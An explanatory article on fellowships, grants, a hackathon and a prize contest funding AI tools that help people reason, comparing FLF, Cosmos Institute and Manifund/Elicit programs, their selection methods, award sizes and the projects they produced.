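# Fellowships, Grants and Hackathons for AI That Helps People Reason

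## What these programs are and why people fund them

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a non-profit that helps start new organisations, uses the term "AI for human reasoning" for AI tools meant to improve how people think, judge, forecast, deliberate or coordinate. An overlapping term, "AI for epistemics", covers tools that help people or institutions find out what is true. Since 2024, a few small programs have paid people to build such tools. FLF runs two of these programs. The Cosmos Institute in Austin, Texas, makes small grants, and the funding platform Manifund and the AI company Elicit held a hackathon together.

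Priori, a tool built by a Cosmos grantee, is a typical example. When an AI model gives advice, its answer reflects choices about tone, emphasis and which values to assume. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants*, Priori shows these choices beside the answer as controls that users can adjust. The rationale is that people defer to long answers because the choices inside them are hard to spot and take effort to challenge. Priori's maker and another grantee are now studying its effect on autonomy, by which Cosmos means a person's capacity to form and act on their own judgment.

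### What each kind of program pays for

A fellowship pays the people it selects a stipend to work full-time for a fixed period, often before they have settled on a project. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* for twelve weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, and asked fellows for roadmaps as well as prototypes, which are first working versions that show an idea can work. An incubator comes in later and helps turn an early project into a lasting organisation. FLF described its program as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator", and said it might support fellows beyond the twelve weeks or help them launch an organisation.

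A fast grant funds a proposed project. The funder decides within weeks on a short application and sends a small sum, usually $1,000 to $10,000 at the Cosmos Institute. The grantee then has 90 days to produce a prototype. Cosmos took the model from Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's grant program. The institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!* argues that such projects are often too quick or too early for research funders and of little commercial interest to AI companies.

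Hackathons and prize contests pay only the winners, after the work is done. At a hackathon, participants build a working demonstration in a day or a few days. Austin Chen of Manifund, whose opening speech appears in Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, called the format a sandbox where nobody has to care whether a project outlives the day. He also called it a way to find the people who care about a small field. A prize contest pays for finished entries, not proposals. So when an idea fails, the funder bears most of the loss in a fellowship or fast grant, and the participant bears most of it in a hackathon or contest.

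The main events so far:

- 2024: Cosmos launched its grants with a first cohort of 19 awards, several of them for essays, lectures or art and not for software. The Cosmos Institute's *Announcing Cosmos Grants* gave 1 November as the next deadline.
- Early 2025: Manifund and Elicit held their hackathon, at which about 40 people produced nine judged projects in eight hours. Austin Chen (2025) posted the results on 14 March.
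- May 2025: FLF announced its fellowship. On 16 May Cosmos and the free-speech group FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression) announced grants for "truth-seeking" AI, on terms that FIRE (2025) published the same day.
- 4 June 2026: Oliver Sourbut and Josh Jacobson announced FLF's prize contest, with entries due on 19 July.
- Between 26 July and 2 September 2026: Cosmos named its largest cohort in the Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees*. The announcement has no date, but it followed the close of applications on 26 July and was online by 2 September.

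### FLF: better decisions before a catastrophe

When FLF announced the fellowship, it warned that AI may change the world so fast that leaders become disoriented, misread their situation or fail to coordinate, and so steer into a sudden or gradual catastrophe. It thought better tools might help everyone follow events, make decisions they can stand behind and work together, which could defuse races and stop small, self-interested groups from exploiting people who are less well coordinated. FLF called the work potentially "decisive in averting existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, but attached no estimate to this very large claim.

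The scope is also wide. In *AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists*, an FLF researcher uses "human" to mean anything from one person to all of humanity, and "reasoning" to mean the whole cycle from noticing and understanding to planning and acting together. The researcher advises builders to start with something a particular audience does badly, then ask what software would help. The researcher thinks builders who start by asking what they could get an AI model to do miss most of the possible designs.

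AI companies already have strong reasons to build useful products, so charities need a reason to pay for them too. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt give the fullest explanation in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They expect the market to produce most valuable applications soon after models make them possible, and think anyone is unlikely to speed one up by decades. An obviously profitable application might arrive only a few weeks or months sooner, but they think one that has weaker commercial incentives or is harder to envision could arrive many months or even years sooner.

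Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt then argue that small gains can matter a great deal while AI is advancing quickly, because they may change the order in which capabilities arrive. A tool that reduces a risk is worth more if it exists before the system that creates the risk. People can also speed up a helpful tool on their own, whereas delaying a harmful one more often requires consensus. They conclude that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this now.

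The argument is weakest on how much sooner outside funding makes these tools available. Many of the funded projects are tools for research, writing and forecasting, which people will pay for, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves expect the smallest gains from funding profitable tools. The case looks stronger for something like a shared public record of the evidence on a disputed question, which has no obvious customer. It is also unclear whether the field ever lacked money. People who continued the discussion after the hackathon, in notes on the website of the prediction-market company Manifold, thought that funding was less of a problem than in other new fields, and that there were too few projects ready to use it. If so, a fellowship that turns capable people into founders addresses the shortage more directly than a larger pool of grants would.

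The FLF researcher and the Forethought authors also worry that the tools could do harm. Tools that help people coordinate also help cartels and cliques. Someone with better foresight than everyone else can use it to gain money or influence, and then use those to increase their advantage. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats. The FLF researcher proposes favouring designs and ways of distributing them that help good uses more than bad ones, but considers how to do this an open problem.

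The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) gave a more modest reason for its 2026 contest in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*. It argued that excellent investigations of disputed questions are rare mostly because they take diligence and time, and that AI can supply a lot of both. FLF wants an "epistemic stack" of layered tools that gather sources, map how claims relate, and assess what to believe, so that one investigator could build on another's work without starting over. It expects to use the results in setting its own strategy and thinks they could redirect millions of dollars a year there, a prediction outsiders could check.

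### Cosmos: keeping people in the habit of thinking

Cosmos is concerned with how AI affects the people who use it. Brendan McCord, the institute's founder, explained part of this concern in Reason's *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025), written with Greg Lukianoff, who heads FIRE, and the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus. The article describes two possible futures. In one, AI becomes a "shadow censor", as hidden ranking rules, fear of liability and flattering prompts narrow what people see until they stop questioning it. In the other, AI raises counterarguments, flags open questions and prompts people to check the evidence.

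Their remedy rests on three ideas from John Stuart Mill, which they call Mill's Trident: people make mistakes, opposing views improve ideas, and even correct beliefs lose their force unless people keep re-examining them. They argue that constitutions protect free inquiry against governments but do not cover private AI systems that filter information. So they want open competition between models, and they want developers to build Mill's principles into the software. The essay offers little evidence that the bad future is coming. Its main illustration is an imagined child with asthma, whose family never hears of an off-label treatment because an AI search shows only approved ones. The claim that AI already guides about a fifth of people's waking hours comes from their own time-use analysis.

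The other half of the worry is that people may lose practice at thinking for themselves. Writing took over some of the work of memory, and printing took over copying, but on Cosmos's account people still formed their own judgments. With AI, they are tempted to hand those over too. In the Cosmos Institute's *A Letter, Year End 2025* (2025), McCord admits to accepting an AI's first draft of an email or a plan because it was faster and good enough. Drawing on Adam Smith, he argues that people become good thinkers by doing the thinking, badly at first. The Cosmos Institute's *AI and American Nihilism* applies the same idea to moral judgment, which it also treats as a capacity people maintain by using it. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), Koralus argues that AI assistants should be designed to help users reach judgments that stay stable under a suitable range of further questions,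 and that communities of truth-seekers, not a central authority, should work out which questions those are.

Whether relying on AI weakens judgment over time is an empirical question. McCord's letter bases its answer on introspection and conversations, which are a reasonable start but cannot settle it.

### Where the two agree and part

FLF and Cosmos both expect AI to shape people's decisions whatever anyone does, think that design will determine whether this goes well, and believe that the usual funders overlook this work. Both also fund tools that lay out sources and disagreements, and either could have funded a fair number of the other's projects.

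They disagree about what would count as harm. In *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*, Johnathan Bi (2025) describes a clever friend who asks ChatGPT where to eat and what to text women on dating apps. The restaurants it suggests are better than the ones he finds himself. Someone who cares mainly about good decisions would have little to object to. Bi, who runs Cosmos with McCord, treats this reliance as the central danger. In *The One Thing You Must Never Outsource*, he writes that the real risk of AI is not extinction but people turning into "mindless sheep".

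The disagreement extends to particular tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list high-quality AI fact-checking among the most promising applications, and hope that forecasting systems with strong track records could help rival parties reach shared expectations. McCord, Lukianoff and Koralus place fact-checking labels on a spectrum of censorship that begins with China's firewall, and Cosmos wants to avoid single confident answers. By Cosmos's standard, an accurate system that everyone trusted and nobody questioned would be a failure, even though it would achieve much of what Forethought hopes for.

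McCord presents his position as a "third way" between fear of extinction and the wish to accelerate AI, with philosophy and classical liberalism as its methods. *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI*, in The New Atlantis, replies that no such position can be neutral, because any account of what technology does for people or to them needs a definite view of the human good, and people disagree about what that is. The objection matters in practice because Cosmos, a grant-maker, wants to reduce "excessive" deference to AI, and someone has to decide how much is excessive.

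### Why now, and how would anyone know?

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who leads Elicit, made a more practical case at the 2025 hackathon. He expected a chaotic few years in which people and organisations would make serious mistakes for mundane reasons, mainly because they had no time to think. He thought they would use AI to help them decide anyway, since unassisted decisions would eventually stop being competitive, so improving those tools was a way to improve many decisions at once.

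He argued that models had just become good and cheap enough to run over every news article or scientific paper, or to check each sentence of a long document, in more detail than had been feasible before. Building the tools had also become easier. A participant could paste a project description into Cursor, an AI code editor, type "please continue" five times and have a working demo.

But a demo that takes only an afternoon to build is weak evidence that the idea behind it is good. Stuhlmüller seems to have seen this, because he then asked what evidence would show that a tool "genuinely improves people's thinking" rather than just being a pleasant interface with knobs to turn. He called this the key challenge of the day and did not offer an answer. FLF made a related point a year later, writing that the hard problems lay in method, workflow and usability as well as in what models can do.

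His question is hard to answer partly because many steps separate a grant from a better judgment. Someone has to apply, get accepted and build a working prototype. People outside the program then have to use it, keep using it, and reason better than they would have without it. Each kind of evidence about these programs bears on a different part of this process.

| Kind of evidence | Link it bears on |
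|---|---|
| Published rules and lists of winners | From application to funding |
| Code, demos and write-ups | From funding to a working prototype |
| Judges' verdicts | How good the prototype looks, and a guess at whether it would help |
| Records of use | From prototype to use |
| Follow-up after the program ends | Whether anyone can go on using it |
| Experiments and surveys | From use to better reasoning |

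Success at one link does not guarantee success at the next. Many people may use a tool that flatters them and reason worse as a result, while a tool that does well in an experiment can disappear when its builder takes a job. FLF told contest entrants that it cared most about whether an entry would "actually help someone reason better", but judges can only predict that from reading the entry. The hackathon's organisers conceded afterwards that live demos had favoured presentation and flashiness over usability.

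Surveys and experiments can both test the final link, but experiments give stronger evidence. A survey can show whether users feel a tool helped them, but people are not always good judges of that. An experiment can compare people who had the tool with people who did not, if the researchers have a way to measure good reasoning. The successes Cosmos reports for its grantees are mostly new companies, published papers and, for one learning app, second place on Product Hunt, a site that ranks new products. These are signs that a project made progress. For Priori, evidence on the final link would have to come from the study its maker is running.

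## How each program chooses people and projects

The four selection processes differ largely because of when the judging takes place. FLF's fellowship and the Cosmos grants pay before the work is done, so the people running them have to judge promise. The judges at the hackathon and at FLF's contest had finished work to assess.

### The FLF fellowship

To recruit fellows, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) asked for "researchers and builders" on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, and encouraged readers to share the notice. FLF addressed its job listing, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, to professionals, entrepreneurs and early-career people anywhere in the world. Candidates applied in writing by 9 June 2025, and FLF then screened and interviewed them. Each fellow would receive a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 for the twelve weeks, $5,000 for computing, and a place in a shared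 office in the San Francisco Bay Area.

FLF was choosing people more than proposals, because fellows would settle on a project only after they arrived, with advice from experts in related fields. This seems sensible in a field where, as FLF put it, many people had not yet had the space to take the possibilities seriously. The drawback is that outsiders can check very little, because FLF's notices included no scoring criteria and did not explain why one fellow might get twice as much as another.

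The timetable also favored people who were between jobs or had unusually flexible employers, regardless of their ideas. The full-time post began only five weeks after the deadline, which is short notice for anyone who has to arrange leave or hand over a job.

FLF does not appear to have published how many people applied to its fellowship, though some related programs publish this figure. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), 240 people applied and 14 got in, or about one in 17. Without a similar figure, people outside FLF can't tell how selective its fellowship was. That makes the fellowship's effects harder to judge, because a very selective program may pick people who would have built something good anyway.

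FLF planned a second round of selection at the end, when fellows would present their twelve weeks of work to possible funders, including FLF itself.

### Cosmos's fast grants

Cosmos requires no credentials, so anyone can apply. The Cosmos Institute says it looks for people with "talent and potential" and for ideas that could become a practical prototype. It accepts both new and existing projects. Teams can apply, but most applications come from individuals. Alex Komoroske, Zoe Weinberg and Darren Zhu lead the program.

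Cosmos will go above its usual $10,000 limit for exceptional proposals. In 2025 it promised decisions in about three weeks. By 2026 the promised time was about four weeks, which is still fast for a grant-maker.

Cosmos runs an autonomy track and, with FIRE, a truth-seeking track. When FIRE announced the truth-seeking track, it described a pool of $1 million in cash and computing credits but did not say how much was cash. The credits came from Prime Intellect, a platform for decentralised AI development. The full pool would cover a hundred awards of $10,000.

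FIRE wanted open-source projects and suggested a few: an AI that challenges the user's assumptions, a debate arena where a live crowd scores competing models, and a tamper-proof public record of every answer an AI gives. Cosmos and FIRE are wary of single confident answers, so a proposal for a highly accurate fact-checker would presumably have a harder time, however good the engineering. They are open about this preference, but it means a grant reflects agreement with their philosophy as well as a judgment of quality.

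The "no credentials" rule has an exception. On its grants page, the Cosmos Institute describes a scholarship track, run with IHS, that is open only to faculty, graduate students and academic researchers. It covers the cost of AI tools for research, typically less than $5,000.

Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures, the model for these programs, places even more visible weight on the person. *Emergent Ventures winners, 57th cohort* (2026), posted on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, introduces most winners with a name, a place, often an age, and a few words about the project. One is a 15-year-old in Dublin working on misinformation and fakes. Another is a scholar in London who wants to publish the remaining papers of the philosopher Leibniz. An outsider can't tell from these entries why these people won and others did not. A drawback of deciding in weeks, with few forms, is that the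 funder leaves little written reasoning behind.

### The hackathon

The hackathon's organisers asked for no proposal at all. They gave participants an ideas document, *Hackathon categories*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber had prepared. It had three categories:

- Tools for thought help someone think a question through. One suggestion was an "honest friend" that finds the weakest points in a draft and explains them kindly.
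- Tools for awareness help people make sense of what they read. An argument parser, for instance, would separate an article's evidence from its assumptions and inferences.
- Epistemic evals are tests of AI models themselves. One idea was to count "microlies", with a blatant falsehood scoring one lie and smaller departures from the exact truth scoring fractions of a lie.

The document said that completely different ideas were also welcome, but Manifund reported that one participant asked whether projects had to fit a category. The organisers regretted not making it clear that this was optional.

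Teams then presented live and answered questions, and three winners split $10,000. Manifund's published comments, mostly by Austin Chen, are the closest thing to a scoring guide. One ambitious project "lost points" for having no working demo. Chen praised a winning team for running its tool on 100 papers rather than showing one or two flattering cases. The judges had little chance to use the projects themselves.

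The organisers later considered allowing more time for trying the projects, or letting the public vote. More time would address the bias they had noticed towards flashy projects, but a public vote might well make it worse if voters had seen only the same short demos.

### The FLF contest

The contest run by the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) had by far the most detailed rules. Entrants had to show how AI could help people investigate a disputed question, using three cases that FLF chose for their differences. The origin of COVID-19 is fiercely disputed. Six statistical analyses of the same evidence gave answers spanning 23 orders of magnitude. The second case was whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole. FLF hopes this question is closed, but the reassurance rests on a large body of physics that few people can follow. The third case, whether eggs are good for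 people, is vague and ordinary. FLF said it would also try entries on other cases, which made it less useful to tune a tool to these three.

An entry could be a working tool, a written procedure or a format for sharing results. FLF also accepted critiques and comparisons of existing methods, though it thought these unlikely to win the largest prizes. The *Judging Criteria* set out seven dimensions:

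- Epistemic uplift: whether the entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case, by showing which evidence drives the conclusion and by keeping the uncertainty in.
- Generalizability: whether the method would work on cases of a different shape.
- Compounding and shareability: whether another team could pick up the output and extend it.
- Scalability: whether results improve with more computing power, better models or more contributors, without depending on one step that somebody designs by hand.
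- Methodological transparency: whether a judge can tell why the method takes the form it does and where its maker is unsure.
- Adversarial robustness: whether the work holds up against readers with an agenda and sources that try to mislead.
- Insight contribution: whether the entry changes how FLF thinks about the problem, for example through a strong counterexample.

The dimensions had no fixed weights. An entry could win a top prize by addressing a few in depth, provided it plausibly engaged with most. "Promising" entries, worth $5,000 to $15,000, offered a mild improvement on existing methods or a partial contribution that FLF would want to build on. "Strong" entries, worth $15,000 to $35,000, offered a notable improvement. "Transformative" entries, worth $35,000 to $50,000, would reshape how people build the next generation of tools. FLF set aside about $200,000 and said it would add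 more if it received enough good work. It later reported awarding more than that amount.

The most useful rule was that judges, before scoring an entry, should check what someone could get on the same question from an off-the-shelf "deep research" tool, which searches many sources and writes a report, or from a careful investigation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An entry had to be "meaningfully better than that." Many AI tools consist of a general model with some instructions and an interface, so without this comparison a judge may credit the tool for what the model would have done anyway. The hackathon's published account doesn't describe judges making this comparison.

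FLF also told judges to prefer a rough prototype with a clear method to a polished one with an opaque method, and to try each tool on a question they were curious about. Both instructions guard against the problem the hackathon's organisers had run into.

Still, the comparison was informal. Each judge could choose a different question and run the baseline differently, so two judges might disagree because they had run different tests. The criteria did not call for blind comparison, in which judges don't know which answer came from the entry. The COVID and egg cases had no agreed answer, so judges had to assess the reasoning largely by reading it. Their reading was limited to about ten pages per entry, and entrants chose which parts they should look at first. A win is therefore decent evidence that informed people preferred the entry to the standard tools in July 2026. It is weaker evidence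 that users would reach better conclusions, and the advantage could disappear as the standard tools improve.

FLF used the contest to find people as well as methods. It expected to pay some entrants to keep building, and estimated a 75% chance of making such an offer to a $50,000 winner. For the strongest entries, it said, this might be "the real prize". Like the fellowship, the contest helped FLF choose people to support, but entrants did the work before FLF made a longer commitment to them.

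### What the money buys

| Program | What the selectors see | Award | Time to do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLF fellowship | A person, with the project still open | $25,000–$50,000 | 12 weeks, full-time |
| Cosmos grant | A person and a proposal | Usually $1,000–$10,000 | 90 days |
| Hackathon | A live demo | A share of $10,000 | 8 hours |
| FLF contest | A finished entry | $5,000–$50,000 | About 6 weeks |

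The fellowship stipend works out to between $2,080 and $4,170 a week over twelve weeks, equivalent to a salary of roughly $108,000 to $217,000 a year. That is enough for many people to leave other work for three months. A typical Cosmos grant works out to between $80 and $780 a week over 90 days, or at most about $19 an hour for someone working 40 hours a week.

Cosmos does not require full-time work, however. At the rates FLF pays, $10,000 would cover one or two days a week for the 90 days, and $1,000 would cover about an hour a week. A small grant is more useful for model credits and hosting, and it also provides a deadline and some encouragement. A large one could support a student through much of a summer or let a freelancer turn down some other work, but neither grant would let a mid-career engineer with a family leave their job.

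A mid-range FLF fellowship costs about as much as seven mid-range Cosmos grants. The smaller grants look like the better use of money if a few projects produce most of the value and nobody can identify them in advance. But if good projects need months of undivided attention, seven part-time efforts may not achieve as much as one full-time one. The published rules don't provide enough information to decide which approach is better. Counting prototypes per dollar wouldn't either, because the two programs ask for such different things.

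The chance of losing makes the contest's figures less generous than they look. Someone who worked full-time from the announcement to the deadline and won $5,000 would have earned about $780 a week, the same as on the largest typical Cosmos grant, but without knowing in advance whether they would be paid. FLF reduced the risk a little by offering early feedback on plans submitted by 21 June. Even so, the terms best suited people who already had a project, such as Bruce Lewis. Lewis (2026) explains in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* that the winning entry was a set of AI add-ons for HowTruthful, a site Lewis was already developing for rating claims and the arguments for and against them.

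The hackathon's $10,000, split evenly among roughly 40 people for eight hours, would have averaged about $31 an hour each. Most of them received no money, so it is very unlikely to have been the main reason to come.

### Do the same people keep turning up?

Several people had more than one role around FLF and the hackathon. Goldhaber used to work at FLF and helped write the hackathon's ideas document. FLF thanked Goldhaber, among others, for help with the contest, along with the hackathon's two hosts, Chen and Andreas Stuhlmüller. Cotton-Barratt helped prepare the ideas document and co-wrote Forethought's case for funding AI tools that help people reason. Two of the hackathon's three prizes went to teams from Stuhlmüller's company, Elicit, and Stuhlmüller was among those who gave feedback on the projects.

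Cosmos also has its own small circle. Cowen, whose program Cosmos copied, is one of its founding fellows. Philipp Koralus, who helped argue publicly for the truth-seeking grants, is a senior research fellow at Cosmos and directs an Oxford lab that it helped create. Priori's maker received a Cosmos grant and then a Cosmos fellowship. But none of the organisers and advisers named here belongs to both groups, so the groups seem to be two small circles rather than one.

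This overlap is normal in a new field, and the people who know most about a subject are often the right ones to judge it. The more serious risk is that they share assumptions about what good reasoning looks like. One example is the idea of a "crux", a specific disagreement that would change the overall conclusion if people resolved it. The hackathon document proposed a "Crux Finder", and FLF's judges were to look for entries that identify cruxes. Yet Tilman Bayer, who built a hackathon project on the related idea of "double-cruxes", said the idea had not spread very far beyond LessWrong's sphere. An entrant from journalism or law might find it harder to impress these judges, even if they did much the same thing under another name or had a good reason for doing something else.

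The hackathon's organisers had hoped to discover more people from outside their networks. They listed Elicit's two prizes among the things that could have gone better, while joking that the result showed how good Elicit's team was. They considered recruiting more widely next time but worried that this would lower the average quality of participants. Chen had said in the opening speech that the field was so small that everyone who cared about it might already be in the room.

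That reply is fairly convincing for early 2025. The prizes are also weak evidence of favouritism. If three of the nine judged projects had come from Elicit, for example, a random draw would have given Elicit at least two prizes about 23% of the time.

It is less convincing for 2026. Lewis, who had wondered whether anyone beyond "a handful of other weird people" cared about the problem, says about 200 people joined the contest's chat group. This suggests an open contest can reach people whom an invitation would miss. However, FLF announced the contest on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which its existing circle already reads, and joining a chat group doesn't mean entering or winning. Emergent Ventures appears to reach further, with recent winners in Ljubljana, Diyarbakır and Perth, but it has had 57 cohorts and a well-known economist's blog to publicize it.

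A better test would compare the share of applicants who already knew the organisers with the share of winners who did. None of the four programs seems to have published those figures. For the contest, FLF could also remove the names from a sample of entries and ask judges outside its network to score them again.

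## Projects built for judges at the 2025 hackathon and the 2026 contest

Hackathon teams had eight hours to build a demonstration, while contest entrants had about six weeks to show that AI could help someone investigate a hard question. The projects differ as a result, but judges at both events had trouble telling a good tool from an appealing interface.

### The three hackathon winners

Good objections to an online essay often appear in the comments, far below the sentence they dispute. Campbell Hutcheson's Symphronesis, one of the hackathon's three winners, helps readers of LessWrong posts find them. According to Manifund, it looks for comments that dispute something in a post, then highlights the disputed passages in different colours. A reader can hover over a passage and jump to the comment.

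The AI model has to detect whether a comment disputes the post and identify which passage it is about. A wrong match is annoying, but readers can catch it by reading the comment. A missed dispute is worse because the passage then looks unchallenged. Manifund's account gives no count of either error. One person who gave feedback thought it a pity that Hutcheson had chosen LessWrong, which already does more of this than any other site. The idea would probably help more on a news site, where comments are usually kept separate from the article.

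Hutcheson was at least as interested in software as in disputes. Hutcheson argued that companies mass-produce software because it is so expensive to develop, and that language models could make it cheap enough for people to have their own interfaces.

The second winner, by Panda Smith and Charlie George, uses a language model to search scientific papers for errors serious enough that the papers may deserve retraction. The model uses only a paper's content, not information about the paper. This restriction is sensible because a detector that considered reputation would be less likely to flag fraud by well-known scientists.

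Smith, who works at Elicit, had expected the model to catch some bad papers but was surprised by how many it found. The literature may be worse than Smith thought, or the detector may raise a lot of false alarms. Smith said they had measured how well it worked on their 100 papers, but Manifund's account gives no error rates.

If the detector had checked 100 sound papers and flagged none, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Suppose one paper in a hundred deserves retraction and somebody runs the detector on 10,000 papers. With a 3% false-alarm rate, even if it caught all 100 bad ones, it would also flag 297 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about three out of four flagged papers would be sound.

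The detector raised a false alarm on an early user's paper. It rated the paper mostly fine but gave it a 90% retraction score because the paper was dated December 2024, which the model treated as a future date. A second run gave 85%. Developers can fix this error by giving the model the current date, but nobody knows how many less obvious errors remain.

Researchers could test this detector with little work, because journals have already identified some of the flawed papers by retracting them. They could mix retracted papers with similar ones that have stood up to scrutiny, and count how often the detector gets each kind right. The retractions would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model might have memorized them.

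David Nachman's Squaretable, the third winner, helps a user choose between options. A language model proposes the options, the factors that matter, a weight for each factor, and a value for each option on each factor. All of this stays visible in a table. Ordinary code then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose someone is wondering whether to change jobs, and the model suggests three factors with weights that add up to ten. The numbers here are invented:

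| Option | Pay (weight 5) | Interest (weight 3) | Free time (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the current job | 7 | 4 | 8 | 63 |
| Join a start-up | 5 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| Go back to university | 2 | 8 | 6 | 46 |

Staying scores (5 × 7) + (3 × 4) + (2 × 8) = 63 and wins by five points. But if the user moves one point of weight from pay to interest, staying drops to 60 and the start-up rises to 62. The best thing about the design is that the table makes this easy to discover. A chatbot that wrote a few confident paragraphs recommending staying would have hidden how close the decision was.

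Ordinary code does the sum, so the arithmetic is always right, but the answer is only as good as the numbers that go in. If the model lists both "free time" and "length of commute", it partly counts the same hours twice. A weighted sum also lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another, which is wrong when the low score is a deal-breaker. Someone with children to support may be unable to live on a student's income, however interesting the course is.

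Austin Chen loved the interface but reported that Nachman didn't seem to think the model's results were that good. Andreas Stuhlmüller suggested adding columns one at a time so that users could check each set of numbers as it appeared. That seems right to me for this kind of tool, because people who receive a full table at once will probably skim it.

### The other six projects

Two projects drafted forecasting questions or predictions from what a user was already reading or writing. Gustavo Lacerda's browser extension proposes forecasting questions about whatever news page is open and offers to post one on Manifold. Chen liked having this in the browser but wasn't sure the questions were any good. Raymond Arnold's tools record nearly everything Arnold types. A model then reads the last two days of the log, works out which projects Arnold is working on, and drafts predictions about them,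 such as whether, within two months, at least three users will say unprompted that a product helped them. The aim is to notice early when a plan is going off track. Chen thought the setup was too closely tailored to Arnold for many other people to adopt it.

Tilman Bayer and Evan Hadfield worked on disagreements. Bayer used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to find double-cruxes, which are cruxes that two opponents share, in each debate from "The Conversation". This weekly *New York Times* exchange between the conservative-leaning Bret Stephens and the liberal-leaning Gail Collins began in 2014, and Bayer hoped to track how the two writers' views shifted. Bayer avoided picking favourable examples, but the only check on the results was whether they looked right. That is a weak check because columnists seldom say what would change their minds, so the model's results are guesses that only Stephens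 and Collins could confirm.

Hadfield's project resembled Polis, a tool that finds consensus by letting people submit statements and vote on them, but it added language models as participants with a range of simulated views. Chen called it the most ambitious entry and thought it might have become his favourite with more time. A simulated participant could usefully raise a view that nobody in the room holds. Its votes are harder to interpret, because agreement among copies of a model may reflect the model's training more than what any group of people would accept.

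The last two projects tried to get a model to give frank judgments. Ben Rachbach and William Saunders built a screener for Manifund's funding platform. It goes through every project, picks out the ones a donor should look at, and summarises how each is supposed to help advanced AI go well. "I actually need this," Stuhlmüller said. Chen, who had tried something similar with middling results, was less impressed by the scores and reasoning but considered offering a bounty for a better version.

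Oliver Habryka entered only a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. It told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to push back instead of flattering the user. Habryka found it imperfect but much better than other attempts at arguing with a model. Later users had mixed results with other models. One got criticism from Claude that changed how they wrote part of a paper, while another found that the prompt made a Google model wordier and worse. Within months, Habryka had moved to a different model and no longer found the prompt very helpful. Anyone relying on a prompt like this would need to retest it with every new model.

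### What the organisers made of the day

The organisers were happy with the event overall, but they received about ten submissions and had hoped for 15 to 20 from 40 people. They considered asking for a firmer commitment next time. They also suspected that a few very good projects matter more than a high average. If so, the low number would be less worrying, but only if the best ideas were among those submitted.

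They also regretted the "unclear path to deployment", which they called a standard problem with hackathons, especially when no company is hosting the event to add features to its own product. A team that builds something for an existing product can hand it to the people who maintain that product, but most of these teams had nobody to take over their work.

Chen had made the case for accepting this in the opening speech that morning. When Stuhlmüller first suggested doing more for the field, the two discussed a grants program or a fellowship, and Chen argued for holding a hackathon first. Participants could try riskier ideas because they had no users to please and no need to make money, and the deadline would force them to build something instead of thinking forever.

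The hackathon took at most 320 hours of work, from forty people over eight hours. That is about eight weeks of full-time work for one person, and some of the forty were watching or judging. It produced nine concrete attempts and public recordings of the demos, which is a good result for so little time if the purpose was to find out which ideas deserve more work. The projects won't help anyone outside the room reason better unless somebody then does that work.

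The comments also suggest that the extra work should go into checking what the models produce. For Lacerda's questions, the Manifund screener and Squaretable, the interface was fine, but either Chen or the maker had doubts about the model's output. Eight hours was enough time to build something people could click on, but not to find out whether they should believe the results.

### Why the contest used COVID, black holes and eggs

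A year later, the Future of Life Foundation asked for tools and methods that would work on three questions with very different difficulties.

The COVID-19 case has an unusually rich public record. In early 2024, Saar Wilf and Peter Miller debated the origin of the virus for 15 hours, with $100,000 at stake. Wilf is the founder of Rootclaim, a company that analyses disputed questions with probabilities. The two judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician, both decided firmly for zoonosis, the view that the virus passed from animals to people. Rootclaim replied that the format had favoured whoever had memorised more.

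The six statistical analyses used a Bayesian method, in which fairly ordinary disagreements can produce a gap as large as the 23 orders of magnitude between their results. A Bayesian analysis starts with the odds between two explanations. For each piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how much more likely it would be under one explanation than under the other, and multiplies the odds by that number. If two analysts differ by a factor of ten on each of 23 pieces of evidence, always in the same direction, their final answers will differ by a factor of 10²³.

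Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose five news reports each favour one explanation by three to one. Multiplying gives 3⁵, or 243 to one, but if all five reports rely on the same official, the right figure is close to three to one. A tool that traced the reports to their common source could change the conclusion more than a sixth report would.

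In the black-hole case, a tool instead has to show a non-physicist which arguments the Large Hadron Collider's safety case depends on, and which of them are weakest or most speculative. Just stating that the collider is safe adds little. But a tool that lists every conceivable doubt could make a settled question look open, and FLF's choice of this case gave judges a chance to notice this mistake.

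With eggs, the first problem is deciding what to ask. "Are eggs good for you?" might be about heart disease, protein or what someone would eat instead, and the answer may differ from person to person. FLF wrote that working out which questions matter, and how to answer them, is sometimes more than half the challenge. Anyone designing a method around the COVID debate would have an easier start, because two opponents had already spent 15 hours defining the question.

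### Three layers of an investigation

FLF wanted more than good answers to these questions. It argued that deep-research tools, AI-maintained personal wikis and the memory files of coding agents already help individuals, but mostly produce material that suits one investigator. Other people can't easily combine it with their own or check it under hostile questioning. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, an earlier LessWrong post, had already described the epistemic stack, whose three layers the contest called ingestion, structure and assessment.

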